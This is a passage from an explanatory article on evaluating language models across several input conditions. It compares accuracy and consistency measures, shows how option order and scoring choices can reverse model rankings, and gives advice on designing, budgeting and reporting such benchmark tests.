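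The stricter rule also changed which model ranked first. The table gives percent accuracy on the benchmark's roughly 1,290 public questions.

| Model | One arrangement | Every rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | **85.1** | 74.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | **85.1** | 76.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | **79.1** |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 82.6 | 70.9 |
| LLaVA-InternLM2-20B | 79.8 | 72.8 |

InternLM-XComposer2 scores 1.3 points below GPT-4v with one arrangement, which could be due to chance, since the standard error is about one point. Under CircularEval it scores 4.8 points above GPT-4v, a difference too large to be chance.

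GPT-4v lost so much partly because of order and partly because it refused 1.8% of the prompts, mostly requests to identify celebrities. Under CircularEval, one refusal fails the whole item. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores on the private part of the benchmark, counting every refused question as correct. GPT-4v rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, which put it ahead of Qwen-VL-Max at 75.5% but still behind InternLM-XComposer2 at 78.1%.

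The stricter rule doesn't always change the ranking. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found broadly the same order of models whether it used one arrangement or required correct answers in every rotation, and concluded that one arrangement is enough for a fair comparison. Models with close scores may still swap places, but if their order isn't important, testing one arrangement may be adequate and takes less computation.

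All-conditions accuracy also gets stricter as the number of arrangements grows. If a model has a 95% chance of being right in each arrangement, independently of the others, it passes 81% of items with four arrangements, 70% with seven and 60% with ten. Questions with more options have more rotations, so they are harder to pass. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark about Japanese comics, has questions with up to seven options, so it also reports majority-vote accuracy for questions with more than four options.

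Mean accuracy has a related problem if the evaluator counts each rotation as a separate question, because questions with more options then carry more weight. In the spatial study, this weighting sometimes raised the average above the score for a single arrangement. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging within each question first, then across questions.

### Stable but wrong

The clearest example of consistency failing as a score comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues had models reason before or after answering. In one part of Winoground, the model reads a caption and picks the matching photo from two, and the second photo is always correct. LLaVA tended to pick the first photo, so it gave the same answer in both reasoning orders 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy was only 0.8% in both. In the mirror-image task, where the first photo is always correct, the same tendency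 made it about 95% accurate.

A consistency score also depends on what the evaluator changes. LLaVA was almost perfectly consistent when the evaluator moved the reasoning, but it would presumably have switched its answer almost every time if the evaluator had swapped the photos.

Jiang and Zhai separate the two kinds of agreement. When a model answers two versions of a yes-or-no problem, let *R* be the share of problems it gets right both times, *D* the share it gets wrong both times, and *U* the share it gets right exactly once. Then

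*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

agreement = *R* + *D*.

If a model solves a problem in only one version, agreement rises just as much when it starts getting both versions wrong as when it starts getting both right. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 solved 56.8% of problems in both versions (*R*), 10.5% in neither (*D*) and 32.7% in only one (*U*). Its mean accuracy of 73.1% therefore includes many problems that it solved in only one version.

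Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. On lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 67.0% on the original problems and 67.5% on the rewritten ones, with 60.5% agreement. With a little reasoning, it scored 64.5% and 53.0%, but agreement rose to 82.5%. The highest reasoning setting was the most accurate on the original problems, but its agreement was 67.0%. Ranking by agreement would therefore put the least accurate of these three settings first.

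The likely reason is that the model mostly repeated one word. If a model says "yes" with probability *q*, regardless of the problem, two of its answers match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At *q* = 0.9, that is 82%. Jiang and Zhai subtract this chance agreement and rescale the result so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-5.4's 82.5% becomes 0.05, which implies that about nine in ten of its answers were the same word. The correction doesn't work for a model that always gives the same answer, because the formula divides by zero.

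Another weakness of flip rate is that it can rise but never fall as the evaluator tries more arrangements, because an item that has flipped once still counts as flipped. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and the same alternative otherwise, at random. The expected flip rate is 10% with two arrangements, 19% with four, 26% with six and 71% with 24. The expected pairwise agreement is about 90% in every case, so it is the better measure for comparing studies that used different numbers of arrangements.

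### When accuracy, flips and recall spread disagree

When Hanna and Feng compared letter-only and reasoning prompts, they also measured flip rate and recall spread to see whether a method that improves accuracy makes answers more stable too. They added a two-stage method, in which the model first answers without seeing the options and then chooses the option closest to its own answer.

In a variant of the two-stage method, a program does the matching by comparing wording. The order of the options can't affect this variant, so its flip rate is zero by design.

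The table shows some of the cases where the measures moved apart. The first figure in each cell is for the letter-only prompt.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Recall spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage, MMLU | 81.8 → 81.6 | 20.3 → 12.6 | 2.0 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning, MMLU | 59.1 → 65.6 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 5.6 → 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-stage, MMLU | 59.1 → 59.4 | 54.7 → 49.4 | 5.6 → 8.8 |
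| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning, ARC | 94.5 → 94.3 | 8.4 → 11.0 | 0.7 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, matching program, MMLU | 81.8 → 46.7 | 20.3 → 0 | 2.0 → 0 |

The two-stage method made GPT-4.1 mini's answers more stable but no more accurate. With Llama, it reduced flips but increased the recall spread. The matching program was perfectly stable but scored very poorly, partly because it couldn't match 155 of the 1,140 answers to any option.

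With reasoning, Llama still changed more than half its answers, although its preference for certain positions had almost disappeared. A control with identical inputs helps to explain this. Hanna and Feng sent the same prompt four times for each of 100 of the MMLU questions, to match the number of rotations in the main test. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer changed.

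| Model | Letter only: rotated | Letter only: identical | Reasoning: rotated | Reasoning: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 1 | 34 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 10 | 53 | 27 |

With reasoning, many more answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, probably because the model wrote a different explanation each time. The flip rate under rotation minus the flip rate with identical prompts fell by at least 40% for every model, and from 45 points to 26 for Llama. Reasoning therefore seems to have made all four models less sensitive to order, though the plain flip rate doesn't show this for Claude, Qwen and Llama. The identical-prompt figures come from only 100 questions, so each could be off by several points.

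Recall spread can also mislead if the evaluator calculates it from a single arrangement. Hanna and Feng also tested a method in which the model sees one option at a time and estimates how likely it is to be correct. The model never sees a list, so an option's position can't affect the estimate, but GPT-4.1 mini still had a recall spread of 3.2 points on MMLU. The questions themselves caused this spread. In 41 of them, the correct answer was an option such as "all of the above", which makes little sense alone, and 37 of those answers were at D. Leaving out the 41 questions raised accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%. Pooling the results of all rotations avoids this problem because every question then counts once at every position.

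### Does consistency only track ability?

If better models are always more consistent, a consistency score adds nothing to an accuracy score. Paruchuri and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate, which seems to support this objection.

Accuracy limits how many items can flip, because every flipped item includes at least one wrong answer. With four arrangements and 95% mean accuracy, for example, at most 20% of items can flip. A very accurate model therefore has to be fairly stable, but an inaccurate one may or may not be.

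Nalbandyan and colleagues found that a weak model can answer more consistently than a strong one. In their five runs with random sampling and a fixed option order, Qwen-2 7B, one of the least accurate models, gave matching answers to MMLU-Pro questions 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the much more accurate Llama-3.1 405B. Qwen-2 7B's agreement was only 65.9% when the options were reordered, so consistency under repeated sampling appears to be a poor guide to consistency under reordering.

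A correlation across models of very different ability also can't show whether consistency separates two models with similar accuracy, and those are the models whose ranking is most likely to reverse. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 to 20 versions of each MMLU question, shuffling the options, removing some wrong ones or adding "none of the above". Mistral 7B and Granite 3.0 8B both had a mean accuracy of 75%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right in at least a given share of the versions.

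| Model | Half | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | **83** | **74** | 65 | 56 | 47 | 33 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 80 | 73 | **66** | **58** | **50** | **38** |

Mistral is ahead if a model needs to answer only half the versions of a question correctly, and Granite is ahead if it has to answer all of them correctly. With 14,042 questions, both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Mean accuracy alone would have shown a tie, so consistency clearly adds information here. It remains to be shown that the more consistent of two equally accurate models also does better in ordinary use.

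### Training for stability

If leaderboards reward consistency, developers will train for it. This could be good, since users benefit from a model that ignores irrelevant changes. But a model can also become more stable without learning anything.

An extreme example is a program that always chooses the option whose text comes first alphabetically. It picks the same option in every order, so its flip rate and recall spread are zero and its pairwise agreement is 100%. It is right about a quarter of the time, so its all-conditions accuracy is about 25%. CircularEval eliminates credit for guessing anew in each order and for always choosing the same letter, but not for guesses based on the options' content.

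Developers can raise a model's all-conditions accuracy by training it to repeat its guesses. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses on the rest. If it guesses afresh each time, its expected mean accuracy is 70% and its all-conditions accuracy is about 60%. If it learns to repeat its guesses, its expected all-conditions accuracy rises to 70%. Its expected mean accuracy stays at 70%, which shows that only its consistency improved.

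Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, developed a training method that rewards stability directly. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Show the model each question in five orders: the four rotations and the reverse of the original.
2. Sample several replies to each version.
3. Give a reply +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
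4. Add +1 if it matches the most common answer across all five versions, and −1 if it doesn't. If there is a tie for the most common answer, every reply gets −1.
5. Make replies that score above the average for the question more likely, and the others less likely.

Apart from small adjustments for length and format, a correct reply earns 2 points if it matches the majority answer and zero if it doesn't. A wrong reply earns zero if it matches the majority answer and −2 if it doesn't. So when the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, a correct reply earns no more than the usual mistake.

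Only some of the gains in stability were real improvements. On JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two answers, training raised the share of items on which Qwen3-8B picked the same answer in both orders from 45.5% to 70.0%. This gain was real, because the share of items it got right in both orders rose from 16.5% to 45.3%, and the share it got wrong in both fell.

On RewardBench, a similar test, Llama-3.1-8B had 82.7% agreement after this training and 76.7% after a competing method. Almost all of the six-point difference came from items the model got wrong in both orders, which made up 20.4% of the test after this training and 14.7% after the competing method. The share it got right in both orders was nearly the same (62.3% and 62.0%). The more consistent model was also less accurate, at 71.0% against 73.7%.

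A model may also learn to handle only the kind of change it practiced. The training moved each option's text to a new position and letter together. When Zheng and colleagues tested the trained Llama model on PreferenceBench, agreement was 87.2% with this practiced change, 62.8% when only the letters changed and 66.9% when only the positions changed. On JudgeBench, however, agreement was 58.3% with the practiced change and 79.0% when only the letters changed. The comparison covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show how much training helped or hurt with the unpracticed changes.

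### One score or several?

A leaderboard is easier to read with one column, and Cavalin and colleagues propose a score for that purpose. Let *a* be accuracy on the original questions and *s* all-conditions accuracy. They define a consistency index, 1 − (*a* − *s*), and multiply it by accuracy:

combined score = *a* × (1 − *a* + *s*).

A model that gets few answers right can most easily score high on the consistency index, because the gap between *a* and *s* can't be larger than *a*. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, BioMistral had an accuracy of 38% and a consistency index of 0.73, while MedLlama3 had an accuracy of 74% and an index of 0.44.

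Multiplying by accuracy puts BioMistral back in last place, but it can also lower a model's score for answering more of the original questions correctly. For a fixed all-conditions accuracy *s*, the combined score rises with original accuracy *a* only until *a* reaches (1 + *s*)/2, and then falls. For MedLlama3, whose all-conditions accuracy is 18%, that point is 59%. MedLlama3 is past it and has a combined score of about 0.33. With the same all-conditions accuracy but only 59% of the original questions correct, it would have scored 0.35. In the worked example, model A would get 0.60 whether it scored 60% or 100% in the original arrangement.

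A weighted average avoids this fault, but someone still has to choose the weight. If all-conditions accuracy gets a weight *w* and mean accuracy gets the rest, model A scores 80 − 20*w* and model B scores 76, so A scores higher only if *w* is below 0.2. The right weight depends on how much a user minds an answer that changes with the order, so it can't be determined from the data.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from other aspects of reliability. It runs each task several times, calculates the share of successful runs, *p*, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 0.60 and Model B would score 1. The formula is useful for tasks without a fixed list of answers because it requires only whether each run succeeded. But an agent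 that fails every run gets a perfect score, so the score is meaningful only alongside a success rate.

For a multiple-choice benchmark, mean accuracy and all-conditions accuracy are the most useful pair. Both count only correct answers, and the difference between them shows how much of a model's score comes from items it gets right only some of the time. Flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, and should appear with the same-input control and the number of arrangements. Recall spread is more useful for finding the cause of a problem than for ranking models. If a leaderboard has to sort by one column, mean accuracy suits users who will ask each question once, and all-conditions accuracy suits users who consider an answer that depends on the order as bad as a wrong one.

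## How should a benchmark test several conditions?

An evaluator should decide what the ranking is for, choose conditions that suit that purpose, fix them before running any model and give every model the same ones. A *condition* here is one configuration used for a whole run of the test. Testing several conditions doesn't have to take more computation than testing one, because the evaluator can use fewer items in each or divide the items among them. Using several conditions helps most when they differ in something like the prompt format or the position of an image, and very little when they are random shuffles of the answer options.

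### What is the ranking about?

International guidelines for clinical trials ask researchers to define the exact quantity they want to estimate, called the *estimand*. Binette and Reiter apply the idea to AI evaluation. An estimand has four parts, which for a benchmark with several conditions would be:

- the metric, such as whether an answer is correct
- the population, meaning the items and conditions that the ranking should cover
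- the rules for collecting data, including how to count a refusal or an unreadable reply
- the summary, such as the mean or the lowest score across conditions

The population and the summary can each change which model wins. In the first worked example, model A scores 80% in arrangement 1 and 70% in arrangement 2, while model B scores 76% and 74%.

| Purpose of the ranking | Model A | Model B | Winner |
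|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use, both arrangements equally common | 75 | 75 | tie |
| Typical use, arrangement 1 three times as common | 77.5 | 75.5 | A |
| Worst case | 70 | 74 | B |
| One product that always uses arrangement 1 | 80 | 76 | A |

A company choosing a model for one product needs only the last row. The people who run a public leaderboard can't know how readers will use the models, so a mean with equal weights is a reasonable default, as long as they state the weights.

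The choice of items matters just as much. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on school math problems in nine languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third in the five languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Twi, and 12th in the other four, which include English and Chinese. Its overall rank of seventh is a poor guide for users of either group of languages.

Sometimes an evaluator wants to find out what each model can do at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about its ability. It therefore allows different prompts for different models for this purpose, but says the scoring should always be the same. An evaluator who uses different prompts should choose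 them on items separate from the test items. Otherwise the prompt that happened to do best on the test items will make the model look better than it is.

### Remove items whose answer depends on the order

Reordering is a fair test only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a question asks about the second image, swapping the images changes the question. Paruchuri and colleagues found that 52 of the 70 items they sampled from Mantis-Eval, a set of questions about several images, referred to an image by its position. They excluded those items from their results on image order, along with 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA.

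The best time to do this screening is before running any models. Paruchuri and colleagues did it after they had drawn a sample of changed answers to study why models change them, so they had to treat that sample's image results as exploratory.

The evaluator should screen items by reading them rather than by checking which answers changed, because removing every item on which a model changes its answer would also remove the effect the benchmark is meant to measure. Besides positions, the evaluator should look for, for example, options that mention other options, phrases such as "as stated above", and stories in which sentence order shows the order of events. An option such as "none of the above" can stay last while the others move.

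Screening can leave a benchmark with too few items. After the exclusions, Mantis-Eval had 18 items, so each answer was worth 5.6 percentage points. The evaluator should publish the number of items removed, because the ranking covers a narrower range of items than the original benchmark.

### Fix balanced orders in advance

Paruchuri and colleagues drew six random orders for each item, saved them before the first run and gave the same ones to all 18 models. If each model had received its own random orders, some of the difference between two models' scores could have come from the orders. They also retrieved the supporting documents once and reused them, so that no model got better search results than another.

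Random orders may not be balanced, though. If an evaluator draws six of the 24 possible orders of four options, there is a 14% chance that the correct answer never comes first. Rotating the list solves this, because each option then appears once in every position. But each option is still followed by the same one, except when it comes last. In the radiator question, light would come right after heat in three of the four rotations.

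A better set of four orders, of a kind that statisticians call a Williams design, balances both:

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | electrical | solar |
| 2 | light | solar | heat | electrical |
| 3 | solar | electrical | light | heat |
| 4 | electrical | heat | solar | light |

Each option appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. It costs the same as four rotations.

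In the first run, the evaluator should assign a random quarter of the items to each of the four orders, then move every item to its next order in each following run. Each run then resembles an ordinary test, with the correct answers spread across the positions.

### Dividing the budget between items and conditions

Suppose an evaluator can afford 6,000 calls per model and wants to measure the average gap between two models. The evaluator could run 6,000 items in one condition or 1,000 items in each of six. If the items and conditions are random samples of those the ranking should cover, the variance of the measured gap is

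*s*²(item)/*n* + *s*²(condition)/*K* + *s*²(residual)/(*nK*),

where *n* is the number of items, *K* is the number of conditions, and each *s* is a standard deviation. The first describes how much the gap varies from item to item, and the second how much it varies from condition to condition. The residual covers everything else, including chance in the output and conditions that affect only some items.

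For illustration, let the three standard deviations be 40, 3 and 30 points. (Together, the item and residual parts come to 50 points, which matches Wang's rule for two models with about 50% accuracy.) With 6,000 items in one condition, the variance is

1600/6000 + 9/1 + 900/6000 = 9.42,

and its square root, the standard error, is 3.07 points. Almost all of the variance comes from having only one condition, and adding more items would hardly reduce it. Here are several ways to spend the same 6,000 calls:

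| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 6,000 items in one condition | 3.07 |
| 2,000 items in each of 3 conditions | 1.99 |
| 1,000 items in each of 6 conditions | 1.80 |
| 500 items in each of 12 conditions | 2.02 |
| 6,000 items, divided evenly among 6 conditions | 1.38 |

When every item runs in every condition, the best number of conditions is about √(*nK*) × *s*(condition)/*s*(item), or 5.8 here, where *nK* is the total number of calls.

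The last row is the most precise because it uses all 6,000 items and all six conditions. But it runs each item only once, so it can't measure flip rate or all-conditions accuracy, which require several answers to the same item. An evaluator who wants both kinds of result can run most items once and a smaller set in every condition.

Testing several conditions has no advantage if the gap between models is the same in all of them, so the evaluator should then use the budget for more items. This is nearly the case when each item on a long test gets its own random option order. If the gap doesn't vary at all between conditions, the standard error is 0.65 points with 6,000 items in one condition and 1.32 points with 1,000 items in six conditions.

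Many benchmarks have a fixed number of items, so the evaluator can't trade items for conditions. With 1,000 items, going from one condition to six lowers the standard error from 3.39 to 1.80 points but takes six times as many calls. Even with unlimited conditions, the standard error would be 1.26 points because there are only 1,000 items.

The terms in the formula depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the ranking is about only two conditions, such as image first and image last, and the evaluator tests both, the formula doesn't need the condition term. It doesn't need the item term if the ranking is about only the items tested. NIST AI 800-3, a report by the US standards agency, uses statistical models to separate such sources of variation and estimate accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. It applies them to 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

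A benchmark usually tests few conditions, so the standard deviation of scores across them is hard to estimate. With six conditions, an estimate of 3 points is compatible with a true value from about 2 to 7. A small sample can also miss a rare condition that causes most of the drop in scores. Binette and Reiter show a similar problem with two methods for predicting house prices. The standard check of each method's accuracy was nearly right on average, but it ranked the worse method first in 75% of trials. Because the worse method usually looked better, a minority of trials with huge errors must have raised its average error.

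### How many conditions do experiments suggest?

Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least five versions of each math problem. They changed the names and numbers in each problem but kept its structure and order. The versions they used to rank models also included an irrelevant sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third on the original problems, with a score of 85.4%, but seventh across five new versions, with an average of 70.1%.

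Two results favor using five versions rather than three. The confidence intervals were about half as wide with five. Four of the top ten models also changed rank between three versions and five, and the ranking changed little after that.

Neither reason is very strong. The usual formula for a confidence interval makes the interval wider when there are only a few measurements, because they give a poor estimate of how much the results vary. Going from three measurements to five halves the interval's width even if the measurements vary by the same amount, although the standard error of the average falls by only 23%.

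An error in the table may explain some of the changes in rank. When the number of versions increased from three to five, GPT-5's score rose from 70.4% to 73.3% and DeepSeek V3's fell from 73.3% to 70.5%, while none of the other 16 models' scores moved by more than half a point. The paper may have swapped the two models' scores for three versions. If so, the only change in the top ten is that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, which had been 0.1 points apart, changed places.

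Nearly every model scored about the same with three, five or ten versions. The formula predicts this when each problem gets its own random numbers, as with random shuffles. The large change came from replacing the original problems, and one new version would probably have shown most of it.

Testing more orders does reveal more flips. Paruchuri and colleagues compared three orders with six on medical questions and found that three revealed most of the flips in half as many runs. When the two Gemini models were tested without images, two runs revealed 47% to 80% of the items that flipped across six. Two orders are therefore enough to show that a model is unstable, but they understate how often its answers can change.

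PromptEval, a method from 2024, saves money by running only a small share of the combinations of items and prompts. It fits a statistical model that estimates how hard each item is and how much each prompt helps or hurts, then uses those estimates to predict the missing results. Its developers reported that it could accurately estimate the spread of a model's MMLU scores over 100 prompts with about as many runs as testing two prompts in full. The predictions depend on the accuracy of the statistical model, so it makes sense to check some of them against real runs.

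### Report the winner and the full ranking separately

For each model, a leaderboard should show the mean score with its standard error, and the lowest and highest scores with the conditions that produced them. For each pair of models, it should also show the average gap with its standard error, the reversal share and the number of ties, because overlapping score ranges don't show whether the two models ever changed places.

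Models that are too close to separate should not get different ranks. But giving them the same rank doesn't always work, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. Giving each model a range of ranks avoids this problem. For example, if two of the ten models on a benchmark are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its rank is between third and fifth.

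A benchmark can support a claim about which model is best even when it doesn't support a full ranking. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, illustrate this with AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. They used one set of results to calculate the percentage of successful attacks in five ways, with a lower percentage being better.

| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
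|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over groups of tasks | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Depending on task success | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Gemini scores higher than GPT-4o-mini in three rows and lower in two, so the reversal share for that pair is 0.4. The most useful result is that Claude ranks first in every row, which a report would leave out if it only described the ranking as unstable.

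The claim that a ranking stays the same under every condition is much stronger than the claim that the same model always wins. With ten models, the first requires all 45 pairs to keep their order, while the second requires this only of the nine pairs that include the winner.

### When voting produces a cycle

An evaluator might want to let each condition vote, ranking A above B if A scores higher in most conditions. With three or more models, the votes can contradict each other:

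| Model | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| B | 78 | 82 | 71 | 77 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 77 | 74 |

A beats B in conditions 1 and 3, B beats C in conditions 1 and 2, and C beats A in conditions 2 and 3. Each model loses to one of the others in two of the three conditions, so a majority vote across the conditions gives no winner and no consistent ranking.

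*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects in published MMLU results. The voters in that study were measures such as accuracy, speed and output length, not input orders. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model to the comparison can reverse the order of two existing ones. On a set of world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which reversed their order. Adding a model caused a swap like this in 44 subjects.

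They prove that majority voting gives a consistent ranking under any of three conditions on the votes:

- The models fit on a single line, such as from small to large, so that each voter has a favorite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. The number of voters must be odd.
- Every group of three or more models splits into two parts such that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which. The number of voters must again be odd.
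- No two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

These conditions guarantee a consistent ranking, but a ranking can be consistent without meeting any of them. Gordienko and colleagues found consistent votes in every case they checked with three accuracy measures as the voters, and in 81% of cases with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

Input orders are more like the first case, because each vote ranks the same models by their accuracy on the same items. Cycles should therefore be uncommon unless the models are very close in accuracy. Even if three equally good models were ranked at random in each of three conditions, a cycle would occur only one time in 18.

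If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first looking for a model that beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning results. The full ranking was consistent on 40 datasets, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

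Most benchmarks can avoid voting by ranking models on their mean accuracy across conditions. Accuracy under different input orders is always in the same units, so it can be averaged. Mean accuracy can't produce a cycle, and adding a third model can't change which of two models has the higher mean. In the example above, B has the highest mean, and the leaderboard can also show that A beats B in two of three conditions. Gordienko and colleagues have good reason to look for alternatives to the mean, because there is no obvious way to average accuracy with seconds.

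### What official guidance asks for, and what developers disclose

NIST announced a draft guideline, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The International Network's guidance, completed in July, builds on AI 800-2 and links to the draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then. AI 800-2 is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

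The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the news site Executive Gov, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors. Paruchuri and colleagues cite the draft's principle of "qualified claims" as a reason to report how often answers change with the order. Under that principle, evaluators who tested only one prompt and one option order would say only that model A beat model B with that prompt and order.

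The International Network also recommends comparing automated scoring with human judgments on a representative sample, and recording each change made to a prompt or scoring guide during the evaluation, along with its reason and effect. Both practices would help when a benchmark tests several conditions. The sample should include replies from every condition, since a scoring program may misread some formats more often than others.

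Developers seem to disclose little about order. Paruchuri and colleagues checked model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models, and found none that reported a flip rate for reordered inputs. Some leaderboards do disclose other settings, such as the effort level.

Published results are often too incomplete for anyone else to test another way of scoring them. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct the claims supported by each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection, and succeeded for only 14. Most of the others lacked the original results or a clear link between the results and the claim. The code was often available, but running it again would produce new answers, which can't show whether the old ranking depended on a scoring choice.

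Benchmark developers can avoid this problem by publishing every reply with its item, condition and score, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they need. If the questions must stay secret to keep them out of training data, developers can still publish the scores under item numbers. Li and colleagues provide a template for disclosing the configuration.

### Cost, unrealistic conditions and favorable choices

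The extra runs are a serious objection for long tasks, where a single run may take hours. But measuring mean accuracy needs no extra runs if the items are divided among the conditions. Measuring consistency does need them, though not on the whole benchmark. Running 500 items in four orders takes 2,000 calls and gives all-conditions accuracy, the share of items answered correctly in every order, with a standard error of about two points.

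A pilot can also show which choices to leave out. Li and colleagues ran their models in a compressed form that fits on consumer hardware, then repeated 18 of the comparisons without compression. The ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of them, so the main experiment probably didn't need to test compression.

Some conditions, such as putting every correct answer at A, are too artificial to count towards a ranking. Others, such as shuffling a set of documents, are realistic even though they look artificial. Few users would shuffle documents deliberately, but as Paruchuri and colleagues point out, a search system or an app often sets the order.

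When people disagree about which conditions are realistic, the evaluator can report two sets of results. Li and colleagues separate a core set, based on the defaults of existing benchmarks and software, from a stress set that adds step-by-step prompts and more random sampling. On XSTest, five of the six possible rankings still appeared in the core set, so the instability didn't depend on the more unusual settings. Qin and Tong separate accepted ways of counting from disputed ones. The first two rows of the AgentDojo table use the accepted ways, and the full order changes only when the disputed ones are included.

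This separation matters because adding conditions can only leave a claim such as "A always beats B" intact or produce an exception to it. In another of Qin and Tong's cases, two of three pairs kept their order under five ways of scoring, but none did under 25. An evaluator who wants to show that a ranking is unstable can therefore keep adding conditions until the ranking changes.

An evaluator can also choose the conditions that favor one model. In the earlier 18–7–1 example, someone who wants model B to win can publish only the seven configurations in which it leads. Honest evaluators can reach the wrong verdict by accident, but this happens less often if they test more conditions. If they pick one configuration at random, they find B ahead 27% of the time. If they pick five, they find B ahead in most of them only 10% of the time.

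Fixing the conditions in advance makes cherry-picking harder. Li and colleagues recorded their settings, the allowed combinations and their measure of instability before seeing the results, and they disclose which choices they made afterwards, including which pairs of models to highlight. But an evaluator could still run a private pilot, then present a favorable set of conditions as neutral. It helps to give a reason for each condition, such as its use in an existing benchmark or product, and to have someone without a stake in the result choose the set. If the benchmark also publishes the results for each item, critics can drop a condition they consider unfair and see whether the winner changes.
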